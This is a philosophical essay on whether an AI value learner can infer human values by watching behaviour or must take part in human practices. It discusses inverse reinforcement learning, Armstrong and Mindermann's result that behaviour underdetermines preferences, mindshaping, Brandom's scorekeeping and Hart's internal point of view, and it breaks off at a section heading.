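# Must a value learner take part in human practices, or can it learn values by watching?

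## Why does watching people leave their values open?

Value learning means working out what people value in order to act on it. In artificial intelligence research, it is an alternative to writing values into a machine by hand. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls writing them by hand a very challenging task. LessWrong's entry on value learning traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. People also learn each other's values, for example when they write a biography or get to know new in-laws.

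On one view, a value learner can learn values just by watching, given enough footage and a good enough method. Some philosophers argue instead that people agree on what someone values partly because they hold one another to commitments, ask for reasons and accept correction, and that an onlooker who does none of this will not find the values it is looking for.

If Ana has told her friends that she has stopped drinking, and then accepts a glass of wine at a wedding, an onlooker who knows about the announcement can explain this in several ways. Ana may value wine, whatever she told people, or she may value sobriety and have slipped, or she may have dropped the resolution without anyone having heard yet. Unlike the onlooker, a friend can walk over and ask her.

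### One behaviour, two unknowns

Researchers who want a machine to do the onlooker's job usually describe a person with three objects. Ana's *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much she wants it. Her *policy* is the full list of what she would do in every situation, including what she would do if the waiter came round twice and what she would answer if a friend asked about the glass. Her *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns what she wants into what she does. It includes both her foresight and any weakness for trays.

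*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a known reward to find good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, but economists had been using a very similar approach since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust show in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The method can work well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

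The method gets this far by assuming that the traveller's planner is rational, or rational with random noise. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(αU), where U is how much the action is worth to the person and α is how reliably the person picks the better option. That is a decent guess for drivers who want to get home, but whether Ana's choices follow her values in this way is the point in dispute. If she accepts wine at one wedding in ten, the formula treats the glass as a random error. If she accepts at nine in ten, it implies that she wants the wine, although someone struggling hard with drink could also relapse nine times.

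Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this smoker's behavior very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. More than a decade later, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

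### Any values fit any behaviour

What if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, and tries to learn it along with the reward function? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked this question and gave their observer every advantage. It knows Ana's surroundings perfectly. It knows her whole policy too, so it can already predict everything she will ever do, and further watching would teach it nothing. All that remains is to split the policy into its two sources. Write p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy. The observer knows π and wants a pair that satisfies

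p(R) = π

which is one equation in two unknowns. The theorem says that for any policy π and any reward function R whatsoever, some planner p makes the equation true. The proof takes a line: let p be the planner that ignores what it receives and returns π regardless. So pick a reward function at random, say one on which Ana cares only about the number of spoons in the room. Some planner leads from a love of spoons to a glass of wine at a wedding, and nothing Ana does will ever contradict it.

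Three other pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are harder to dismiss than the one about spoons, because an observer can build them from Ana's own behaviour.

In one of them, Ana wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and an *indifferent* planner produces her actual behavior, including taking the glass, whatever the reward function is.

On another reading, Ana wants to do exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to the action that her policy contains for each situation and 0 to every other action, and a *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Ana then wanted to announce that she had stopped, wanted the wine, and will want to feel bad about it tomorrow, and none of this counts as a mistake. Econometricians know a similar pair of planner and reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that you can always set the reward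 for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, but it is in general the wrong reward.

If both signs are reversed, the reward function gives −1 to everything Ana does, and an *anti-greedy* planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward. On this reading, Ana hates wine, weddings and her friends, and always does what she hates most.

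All three predict Ana equally well, but they lead a machine to act differently when it tries to help her. With the zero reward, it has no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair, it treats her life as already perfect and leaves the tray where it is. With the anti-greedy pair, it takes the glass out of her hand and then stops her from hugging the bride.

The possible damage has a lower bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The *regret* of a course of action is the gap between the best total reward available and the total it achieves. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. If it has no idea which reward function is Ana's, no course of action can guarantee a smaller regret.

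Specialists already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, changes nothing about which option is best, so it does no harm that behaviour cannot reveal the scale. And a perfectly rational person may leave some rewards open simply because a single environment never brings them into play, in which case watching the same person in enough other environments closes the gap. Unknown irrationality is worse, because more environments need not help: the observer in the theorem has the complete policy already. (Whether a learner can do better by choosing its tests or its questions needs an argument of its own.)

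Seeing Ana's inner workings as well as her behavior might not settle what she values. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes a device whose whole program is visible. It has two buttons to press, and an outsider has a switch. The device presses one button until the outsider flips the switch, then presses the other until the outsider flips it back. The device may want to press the first button, with the switch overriding it, or it may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it to do so, or the switch may change what it wants. Armstrong's human equivalents are, respectively, coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations, and a change in what gives pleasure. With the waiter's tray in place of the switch, these are nearly the onlooker's explanations of Ana's behavior.

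Sometimes seeing how a person reaches a decision would show which values produced it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. Either she wants money and expects to win because of the odds, or she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and expects to lose because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If Alice ran on code, someone reading it could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low. But the reader would have to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and quantities in a brain have no labels.

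### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The paper's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, does not rule out these readings. It would be natural to expect that it does, since the readings seem contrived and scientists routinely use this preference to reject contrived hypotheses.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. Start with the shortest program for any pair that fits Ana, sensible or not. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, and you have a program for her policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair: "return this policy whatever the input", with a reward of zero, or "reward 1 for whatever this policy does", with a search for the maximum. So if K stands for program length,

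K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair that fits) + c

where c is the small cost of those extra lines. No reading of Ana, however wise, can be much simpler than the silly ones.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't separate a sensible reading of someone's behavior from its opposite. Suppose Ana values sobriety but gives in when a glass is within reach. If we reverse both what she wants and how she pursues it, we get a woman who longs to drink but is so bad at getting what she wants that she stays sober at every party but this one. The two accounts are almost equally long, but Ana would need opposite kinds of help depending on which is true.

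Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible account is much longer than the degenerate ones, since it must specify how strong each human weakness is and where it applies. One example they mention is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers shift people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people want and where they go wrong has to include facts like that. The degenerate accounts can omit them because they don't describe errors that vary from case to case.

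They present this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the case. If people really do act on wants plus weaknesses, every program for Ana's policy has to encode the weaknesses somehow, so a sensible account can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce her behaviour. The razor would then favour the sensible account, but how strongly depends on the constant c. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program, so ten bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. A pair of minus signs may add almost no length, so the mirror image survives whether or not the razor favours the sensible account.

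Program length also depends on the programming language. One can design a language in which the sensible account of Ana is the single character 0 and every rival runs to a million pages, and in that language the result is false. For any two languages, the difference in length stays below some constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The proof therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or searching for a maximum, are short to write. Nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable in general. But an engineer who avoids the result by picking a language in which stories about temptation and resolve are short has built the answer into the learner.

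Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof in another appendix that penalizing running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version, finds the proof suggestive, but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the complexity penalties engineers use when training machine learning systems.

A similar argument applies to physics, but physicists have not given up Occam's razor because of it. One could say that the universe began with a complete record of everything that would ever happen, and that the laws of nature merely read it out. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay by Armstrong, responds to this comparison with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. No evidence will ever distinguish this theory from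 general relativity, but that doesn't matter for physics, since both make the same predictions. Two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour will likewise always keep the same relative probability. In her case the difference matters a great deal, because someone who wants to help her will act differently depending on which account they hold.

### What people share and the observer lacks

Data and simplicity are not enough to choose between the readings. A learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or mistaken, which behaviour alone cannot supply. If we assume that what Ana says calmly beforehand counts for more than what she does in front of a tray, the wine was a slip. If we assume instead that people show what they want when the moment comes, her announcement did not reflect what she wanted. Both assumptions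 fit every fact about her conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without an added premise.

An observer can learn a great deal about people's values from their behaviour if it makes a good assumption about how the two are related. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that an irrational person can reveal more about a reward function than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. So the obstacle is the observer's ignorance of which human weakness is at work, not the weakness itself. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's accumulated regret stays small in the long run, it can infer nothing general about their preferences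 beyond the favourite action in each situation. If it assumes the noisy formula instead, it can bound its error about the whole reward function.

Evans and colleagues built one such assumption into a working program. Their simulated people discount the future hyperbolically, which means they multiply the value of a reward at delay d by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). They take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and change their minds when day 30 arrives. If a figure on a map heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, the program can infer that the figure preferred the café and gave in to temptation. Ana fits the same pattern, since she meant her announcement but took the glass once it was in front of her.

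Human judges tended to agree with the program. When 120 people rated explanations of two such walks, knowing that the figure had gone to the café before, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In another test, 50 people saw the figure choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54 percent still judged that it preferred the café, where the program put the probability at 59 percent. With a margin of error of 7 points either way, this is weak evidence that people and the program reach the same verdict. People resembled the program more in the kinds of explanation they gave. Asked to explain a walk in their own words, without any history of the figure's choices, they mostly offered taste, false belief or temptation, and hardly anyone proposed anything outside the researchers' categories.

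People constantly judge one another irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must be using "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". They acknowledge that the sharing is limited. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people within one culture disagree about what rationality requires, and the order of the questions can change what a person reports about their own values.

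In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes the shared assumptions to evolution. He argues that having preferences is an interpretation of a person, not a fact about them like having a pulse, and that humans all reach roughly the same interpretation because they model each other with the same inherited empathy. A machine without that empathy could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and in his words "it would not be wrong". A reader posting as Veedrac objected that the theorem concerns abstract functions and has not been extended to real people, for whom competently pursuing something good may well be a simpler hypothesis than bungling the pursuit of something bad. The objection has some force, because nobody has shown that the mirror-image Ana is as simple as the ordinary one once a theory must also describe her brain.

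People may instead acquire the assumptions by growing up among others who correct them. Some philosophers hold that much of this correction is *mindshaping*, which makes minds and conduct fit shared expectations rather than detecting what is already in them. An engineer could also, in principle, program the assumptions into a machine that has never taken part in human practices. The theorem shows that a watcher needs something besides what it observes, but not where that must come from. Concluding that a value learner must take part in human practices therefore requires further premises.

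### Four positions and three claims

"Taking part" can mean several things, and a learner can relate to Ana in at least four ways. A *passive observer* only records what she does and what she says to others. An *experimenter* chooses the situations in which it watches her, for instance by sending the waiter round with sparkling water next to the wine. An *addressee* is trying to understand Ana, and she knows it, so she acts or speaks partly to inform it. For example, she catches its eye, lifts the glass and mouths "just for the toast". An *answerable participant* can demand reasons from Ana and owes her reasons in turn. The friend who says "I thought you'd stopped" is in this position, and Ana may reply that the friend promised not to keep count.

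A friend at a wedding is usually in several of these positions at once, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. If a learner understands Ana better after talking to her, the improvement may come entirely from a well-chosen question or from her wish to be understood, and not from anyone being answerable.

The case for taking part also conflates three claims that can be true or false independently. The *evidence claim* is that taking part yields evidence that watching does not. Ana's reply to her friend is an obvious candidate. But the theorem's observer already knows what she would reply, because her policy includes it, and still cannot tell whether the reply is honest, confused or one more thing she does for no reason. A defender of the evidence claim can answer that no real observer has anything like the complete policy, and that a conversation may be the easiest way to learn the part that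 matters.

The *competence claim* holds that only those who have learned to follow a norm can reliably recognise what it requires. For example, people learn to judge whether a toast counts as drinking, for someone who has said she has stopped, by getting such things wrong in company. If the claim is right, the missing normative assumptions are more like a skill acquired through practice than a list an engineer could write out.

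The *constitution claim* goes furthest. It holds that what a person values is partly settled in exchanges with others, so the answer does not always exist beforehand. When the friend asks, Ana may not yet know whether one glass breaks the resolution. By saying that it does not, and letting her friends hold her to that, she helps decide what the resolution was. This conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, which assumes a finished reward function behind the behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that picture, disputing that preferences adequately represent human values. A defender of watching could reply that if Ana's answer is predictable, a good enough observer could foresee both the exchange and what it would settle without taking part.

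## How do people make their values readable to one another?

Ana's friends see the glass, remember the announcement and think "oh dear", without considering explanations that involve spoons. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly explained this ease as skill at detecting values that are already in the other person's head. Some think people have a rough theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Others think people imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own minds as a model.

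McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that this leaves out what Ana herself contributes. Her friends can read her largely because she has spent her life making herself readable. People learn to think and act in ways that others can make sense of, expect the same of others, and complain when they don't get it. Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want "folk psychology", and McGeer calls this account of it the *regulative view*.

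### Learning to play

McGeer uses chess as a model. You can tell a beginner the rules, but playing well takes practice and a great deal of correction from other players, until the beginner thinks in the way the game requires. This skill brings what McGeer calls a "practice-dependent" gain in understanding. A good player sees that her opponent is after her bishop, usually without working it out, while someone who can't play sees a hand moving a piece of wood. The two players can read each other's moves because both regulate their play by the same rules and strategies.

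Suppose a chess player's opponent moves a rook diagonally. A program doing inverse reinforcement learning would treat the move as evidence about what the opponent wants. The player would say "you can't do that". She assumes that one of them has strayed from the rules they share, so the two of them sort out which one it was, and she doesn't look for a new theory to explain the move.

McGeer draws three lessons from the game. Becoming a player mainly means learning to regulate yourself, and the ability to read other players comes with it. You can count as a player with modest skill, as long as you are ready to take and give correction. And you never outgrow the need for other people, since even strong players depend on each other to keep up their standard of play.

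McGeer thinks all three carry over to everyday life, where there are far more norms. The core norms cover what to believe on the evidence, what to desire given your needs and your ties to others, and what to do in light of those beliefs and desires. Other norms are local. In Japan, she notes, it is rude to hold the gaze of someone of higher status, and quick glances away show respect. A Western visitor may mistake the same glances for shiftiness.

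Tadeusz Zawidzki reached a similar view in his 2013 book *Mindshaping*, starting from a problem much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. Behaviour depends on networks of beliefs and desires, so infinitely many combinations of them fit any finite stretch of it. Zawidzki calls this the holism problem in *What Is Mindshaping?* (2026). He argues that people narrow the possibilities in advance by making their minds more alike. They imitate each other closely, teach, enforce norms, and tell stories about themselves that they then try to live up to. As a result, when we interpret other people, the facts they find relevant and the outcomes they prefer are usually familiar to us. Huebner's review of the book, also titled *Mindshaping*, quotes Zawidzki's claim that prediction became easier "by making targets of interpretation easier to interpret", not through a better theory of mind.

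None of this refutes the theorem. However thoroughly a village trains its members, each villager still has a policy, and the mirror-image reading still fits it. But mindshaping does support the normative assumption that picks out the sensible reading. An engineer who assumes that calm announcements count for more than what people do in front of a tray is guessing about human beings, though the assumption is a good one partly because people like Ana's friends hold each other to it. People who expect a reproach for ignoring their own announcements will try harder to stick to them.

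### What Ana undertakes

Many philosophers distinguish values from mere desires. They take a value to be something like a desire that a person privileges, even though it often moves her less than her other desires do. For McGeer, values are desires that a person thinks she ought to have and tries to regulate herself by. At the wedding, Ana's desire for wine may well be stronger than her desire to stay sober, in the sense that she drinks. She still values sobriety if she thinks she ought to want it and tries to act on that desire, say by asking the waiter to skip her or by leaving before the speeches. So counting her drinks would be a poor way to learn her values.

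The definition awkwardly allows people to value things that are bad for them. McGeer grants that the norms people regulate themselves by can be harmful, and mentions norms about gender and race. A woman who works at wanting to be quiet and obliging, because everyone around her thinks she should, would count as valuing those traits, but it would not be good for her if a machine helped her develop them. People can dispute such norms, though. Apperly and Fernández Castro (2026), in *Mindshaping*, give the example of the neurodiversity movement, which contests the expectations others have of people labelled autistic.

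Ana also tells people what she values. McGeer thinks much self-report is closer to authorship than to observation. If a friend asks Ana whether she still wants to stay off drink, she will probably think about drink, her health and last New Year's Eve, and hardly at all about the contents of her mind. In answering, she makes up her mind again, or changes it. Her answer has authority because she is forming the attitude and has to live up to it afterwards, whereas the usual explanation is that she can look inward and has the best view of her own desires.

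"I don't drink" is therefore partly a commitment. If Ana's conduct doesn't match it, she has to change what she does or what she says until the two fit, because closer introspection won't fix the mismatch. On McGeer's account, she keeps her authority after one lapse as long as she can still respond when somebody points it out.

*First-person Folk Psychology* (de Bruin, 2016) describes a case close to Ana's. You have decided to stop smoking, but a couple of months later the habit is proving stronger than you thought. You keep reconsidering the decision and always reach the same conclusion. Your partner suggests that you stop deliberating and tell your friends and family not to give you cigarettes. De Bruin argues that Richard Moran, a philosopher who also thinks that people make up their minds instead of inspecting them, would call this bad advice because it treats you as an object to manage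 and not as someone with reasons. De Bruin sides with McGeer, who sees such arrangements as part of governing yourself. He calls self-regulation "upward" when people bring their actions into line with what they have avowed, and "downward" when they give up the avowal because the habit is too strong.

When the friend says "I thought you'd stopped", Ana can put the glass down, and the resolution is back in force. Or she can say that she gave up the resolution weeks ago and hadn't got round to telling anyone, and then it is over. McGeer describes how feelings help with this. One person shows resentment, the other apologises, and forgiveness renews their trust in the norm. But after the same apology at six weddings, the friend will probably stop treating "I don't drink" as settling anything. De Bruin thinks others generally withhold authority from people who keep failing to live up to their words,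 and expect them to change their minds instead.

Some philosophers who otherwise favour mindshaping doubt that people should grant this authority by default. Fernández Castro, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Normalcy*, point to self-stigma, where people describe themselves in damaging terms picked up from others. If Ana says "I'm just weak", a value learner that treated every self-description as a commitment would hold her to it, which a good friend wouldn't do.

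### Keeping score

Zawidzki grounds mindshaping in the work of Robert Brandom, whose 1994 book *Making It Explicit* describes more exactly what Ana and her friends are doing. Brandom compares a conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on every other. The score tracks each person's *commitments* and *entitlements*. Her commitments are what she has undertaken to stand by, including whatever follows from it. Her entitlements are the commitments she has a right to. When she asserts something, she takes on a commitment, allows others to repeat the assertion on her authority, and takes responsibility for giving reasons if someone challenges her. Two commitments are incompatible if having one rules out being entitled to the other.

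When Ana announced that she had stopped drinking, her friends took her to be committed to turning down drinks. Nobody asked her why, so she was entitled to that commitment by default. Taking the glass doesn't cancel it, but she now seems committed to two incompatible things, and her friend is asking her to resolve the conflict. "It's only for the toast" means that her resolution never covered toasts, so she is entitled to both the resolution and the drink. "I've given up on that" withdraws the commitment. "I know, I know" keeps it and concedes that she wasn't entitled to take the glass.

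No one keeps the official score of a person's commitments. Ana's cousin, who thinks that giving up drink obviously includes toasts, will attribute to Ana a commitment she doesn't acknowledge, and the two can argue about it. Brandom's scorekeepers need to track both what a person takes herself to be committed to and what they themselves think follows from it.

A commitment isn't yet a value, though. Ana may be just as committed to attending the cousin's harp recital. The score shows what her friends can hold her to, but they may need to know more to tell how much she cares.

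### Squirrels, triangles and strangers

People readily explain the behavior of things that don't follow their norms, which is evidence against the idea that they can read each other because they follow shared norms. We say, for example, that a squirrel ran up a tree because it was afraid of the dog. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. Viewers explained the movements by what the shapes were thinking, feeling and trying to do, and their explanations were surprisingly alike.

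McGeer's reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Any animal that behaves flexibly and stays alive must roughly conform to the core norms of rationality. It has to form more or less the right beliefs about dogs, want more or less what it needs, and act accordingly. We can therefore predict the squirrel by asking what it ought to believe, want and do. But unlike people, the squirrel conforms to these norms without representing them, discussing them or correcting itself by them, so we understand it only up to a point. McGeer contrasts it with a Dr Jones, who darts into her office because she does not want a scheming colleague to lobby her before a departmental meeting. We understand this at once, although it is much more intricate than anything the squirrel does.

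The reply works for squirrels, but triangles have no needs and don't have to survive, so their apparent rationality must have another source. They also have no minds, so the viewers who agreed about them were interpreting the film in the same way rather than discovering anything. Agreement about what someone wants can therefore come entirely from the interpreters.

The squirrel example also supports learning by watching. Observers who share no practices with an animal can still learn some of what it wants if they assume it is fairly good at getting what it needs. If McGeer is right, the same method would show that Ana likes to be warm and fed, but it would work much less well for determining whether a toast counts.

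McGeer also uses autism as evidence. Psychologists had long studied the trouble autistic people have in working out what others think. She points out that non-autistic people have just as much trouble making sense of autistic people. That would be odd if non-autistic people were good mindreaders, but we would expect it if the two groups regulate themselves by different norms.

Autistic scholars have developed a similar idea, the "double empathy problem", and some of the evidence since McGeer wrote fits it. The review *Communication in Autistic Adults* cites work in which non-autistic people struggled to understand autistic people's mental states. The two groups also seem to follow different rules in conversation. The review reports that more eye contact and more small signals of listening go with better rapport between non-autistic people, but with worse rapport between autistic people.

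A more direct test has had mixed results. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 people pass a story along chains, as in the game of telephone. Details disappeared faster when autistic and non-autistic people alternated than when the chain was all autistic or all non-autistic. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites, in chains of six, and added a factual passage. This time the mixed chains did no worse. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. The team suggests that the results may have changed because the new sample was more varied, since age, gender and much else also affect how well two people get on.

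In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025), 143 adults built towers in groups of four for five minutes. Autistic participants reported less rapport when their group included non-autistic people, but non-autistic participants reported no similar drop in mixed groups.

Retelling a story takes little insight into the other person's mind, so the failed replication is only weak evidence against McGeer. Still, "just as much trouble" was too confident. Even where people do fail to understand each other, norms need not be the cause. Crompton and colleagues also cite studies in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted the actions of their own group better, and the two groups are known to move differently. People who move alike might be able to read each other before anyone has corrected their behavior.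 Sharing norms may not be enough for understanding, either. *All the workplace is a stage*, a 2026 paper, suggests that neurodivergent people at work can misunderstand one another because they judge their interactions by the majority's norms and try hard not to violate them.

### Which comes first, reading or shaping?

McGeer and Zawidzki both accept that people read minds as well as shape them, but they put shaping first. Peters argues in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading* that neither comes first, because each depends on the other to work well.

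Peters argues that a friend can't believe Ana wants to stay sober just by deciding to, and needs some evidence about her mind. A defender of scorekeeping can reply that the friend only has to keep track of what Ana said and what it commits her to. But if Ana had grimaced and trailed off as she made her announcement, Peters thinks her friends would hesitate to count her as committed. They would be monitoring her conviction as well as her words, and would doubt that she could live up to the commitment.

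This is less persuasive for promises than for beliefs. We hold people to promises they never meant to keep, and may be angrier with them because they never meant to. But someone who wants to know what Ana values, and not only what she can be blamed for, needs to know whether she meant her promise.

Peters also argues that shaping works best when the shaper seems convinced. In a 1975 experiment, Richard Miller and colleagues repeatedly told some children that they *were* tidy and others that they *should be* tidy. The first group littered much less and the improvement lasted, whereas the second improved moderately and then went back to littering as much as the control group. In studies of schools, pupils were more likely to live up to a teacher's high opinion when the teacher was certain of it. "You don't drink" may therefore help Ana more than "you shouldn't drink", but only if she can tell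 that her friend believes it, which takes mindreading. The littering experiment supports only half of this, because although it suggests that the children thought the adults were sincere, the adults had not found out which children were tidy before telling them so.

Zawidzki says the main challenge to his view is a related problem he calls bootstrapping: it is unclear how people could have begun shaping each other to meet expectations if they could not already read each other reliably. According to Huebner, Zawidzki's 2013 book answers this by appealing to something simpler than full mindreading. Young infants treat hands, boxes and teddy bears as pursuing goals by efficient means, and this may be enough to get imitation and correction started. This answer is reasonable, but it means that some reading of goals comes before the shaping, and infants can do that much by watching.

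People may also need less shaping than Zawidzki supposes. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, an essay on the cognitive science site Cognition and Culture, questions whether mindreading was ever intractable. In a standard test, a puppet called Sally puts her marble in a basket, and another puppet moves it to a box while she is away. Children who say that Sally will look in the basket have not ruled out that somebody told her about the move. The essay argues that they don't have to, just as you don't have to refute philosophical scepticism before trusting your eyes. A belief can be warranted if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has never considered the alternatives. Peters adds that stereotypes also narrow the options, and that many are accurate without anyone having been shaped to fit them.

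So Ana's friends are entitled to think "she slipped" without a word about spoons, but only if their snap judgements are reliable, and we still need to explain why they are. Mindshaping is probably part of the explanation, though Peters gives good reasons to think it isn't all of it.

### How much of this requires taking part?

The competence claim gets the most support here, because McGeer treats reading people as a skill that comes with practice and correction. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, reach a similar conclusion from the same two gaps that face a learner who only watches: the evidence fits too many states of mind, and people are not fully rational. They argue that we fill the gaps with background assumptions and norms absorbed from dealing with others, much as we pick up what counts as funny or rude in a group. They count mindreading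 as successful when it produces interpretations that other people, including the person being interpreted, would find plausible and appropriate.

They call this coordination "asynchronous" because, once you have learned it, you can do it alone. A friend of Ana's who missed the wedding and hears about the glass on Monday can still understand it. If taking part matters in this way, it matters during training, and a trained interpreter can then just watch.

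It is less clear whether the training has to involve taking part. Apperly and Fernández Castro report that, in a sample of 2,500 adolescents and adults, people found it easier to read those who resembled them, as you would expect if people rely on shared norms to read one another. But Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, compare minds to faces and think that a person's skill may reflect the range of minds they have met. If exposure is what counts, a passive observer can get plenty of it. Most corrections are also public, so someone who never touches a chess piece can still hear "you can't do that" and learn how rooks move. McGeer shows how people usually acquire the skill, but not that this is the only way to acquire it.

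McGeer also gives the constitution claim a definite meaning. If Ana's value is a desire she regulates herself by, and answering her friend is part of the regulating, then the answer helps make the value what it is. Anyone who thinks values are something deeper than this can reject the definition and say that the friend changed only what Ana does about her values. Even on McGeer's definition, however, the learner doesn't have to take part in the shaping, because it could watch on camera as Ana and her friends settle what the resolution covers.

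There is least support for the claim that taking part provides evidence that watching doesn't. The friend's challenge draws out something that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but everyone within earshot hears the reply. The friend's advantage over the onlooker is being able to ask when nobody else does, and neither McGeer nor Zawidzki measures how much that is worth.

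## Can an outsider understand a norm without accepting it?

Suppose a waiter at a wedding overhears Ana's friends say that she has resolved to give up drink. He thinks giving up drink is silly, but when he brings her the trifle, he tells her it contains sherry. He seems to understand her resolution well enough to apply it to a pudding nobody had thought about, even though he doesn't accept it. Several philosophers have argued that understanding a norm requires some kind of participation. Whether the waiter is a counterexample depends on which kind they mean.

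### The observer at the traffic light

The best-known example of an onlooker in this dispute comes from H. L. A. Hart's *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagines someone who has studied a traffic signal for some time and says only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. To this observer, the light is a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal to stop, which gives them a reason to stop and grounds for complaint against anyone who doesn't. Hart thinks the observer misses "a whole dimension of the social life" of the people he is watching.

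Hart was attacking the theory that having an obligation just means being likely to suffer for disobedience. If that were right, we would contradict ourselves by saying that a man had a duty to report for military service but had bribed the police and the court, and so was in no danger at all. People say such things and understand each other perfectly. In steps, the argument about the observer goes like this:

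1. People who have a rule treat a breach of it as a reason for criticism, as well as a sign that criticism is likely.
2. An observer who records only regularities of behaviour can report the breach and the criticism that follows, but cannot say that one is a reason for the other.
3. So this observer cannot describe the group as having rules or obligations at all.

Hart thinks such an observer could predict hostile reactions fairly well, and could even live among the group without getting into trouble. At the wedding, the observer would know that when Ana takes a glass, her friend's eyebrows go up.

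But the observer chose this handicap. Hart also describes a less extreme observer, who does not accept the rules himself but reports that the group accepts them. This observer can say that drivers stop because they regard a red light as requiring it. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), points out that Hart himself takes this outside position as a theorist of law. Shapiro shows that Hart's "internal point of view" means the attitude of accepting a rule, not the view of insiders, as readers often assume. Many insiders lack this attitude. The "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, is an insider because he lives under the law, but his point of view is external because he cares only about avoiding punishment.

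Accepting a rule is less demanding than it sounds. On Shapiro's reading, you accept a rule if you are disposed to conform to it, to criticise people who don't, to let others do the same, and to use words like "ought" and "wrong" in that criticism. Your motive can be anything, so a judge who applies the law only for the paycheck can still accept it.

Hart's argument therefore shows that to understand a norm you must be able to say that *somebody* accepts it, but not that you must accept it yourself. Anyone learning values by observation still has to tell the bad man from the conscientious driver, since both stop at the light. The milder observer has to consider whom they reproach, how they talk, and what they would do on an empty road at night, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all that evidence too. Hart, who was writing about law, assumes that a sensible observer can recognise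 acceptance.

"Taking part" in a norm can mean at least three things: *imagining* how things look to people who follow it, having been *trained* to follow it, or being *bound* by it. A tourist who has never seen a traffic light is bound by a red one, despite having no training and no idea what it means to the locals. A retired referee has the training but is no longer bound by the rules of play. A novelist may imagine a code of honour that nobody taught her and nobody could hold her to.

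### Which actions are the same?

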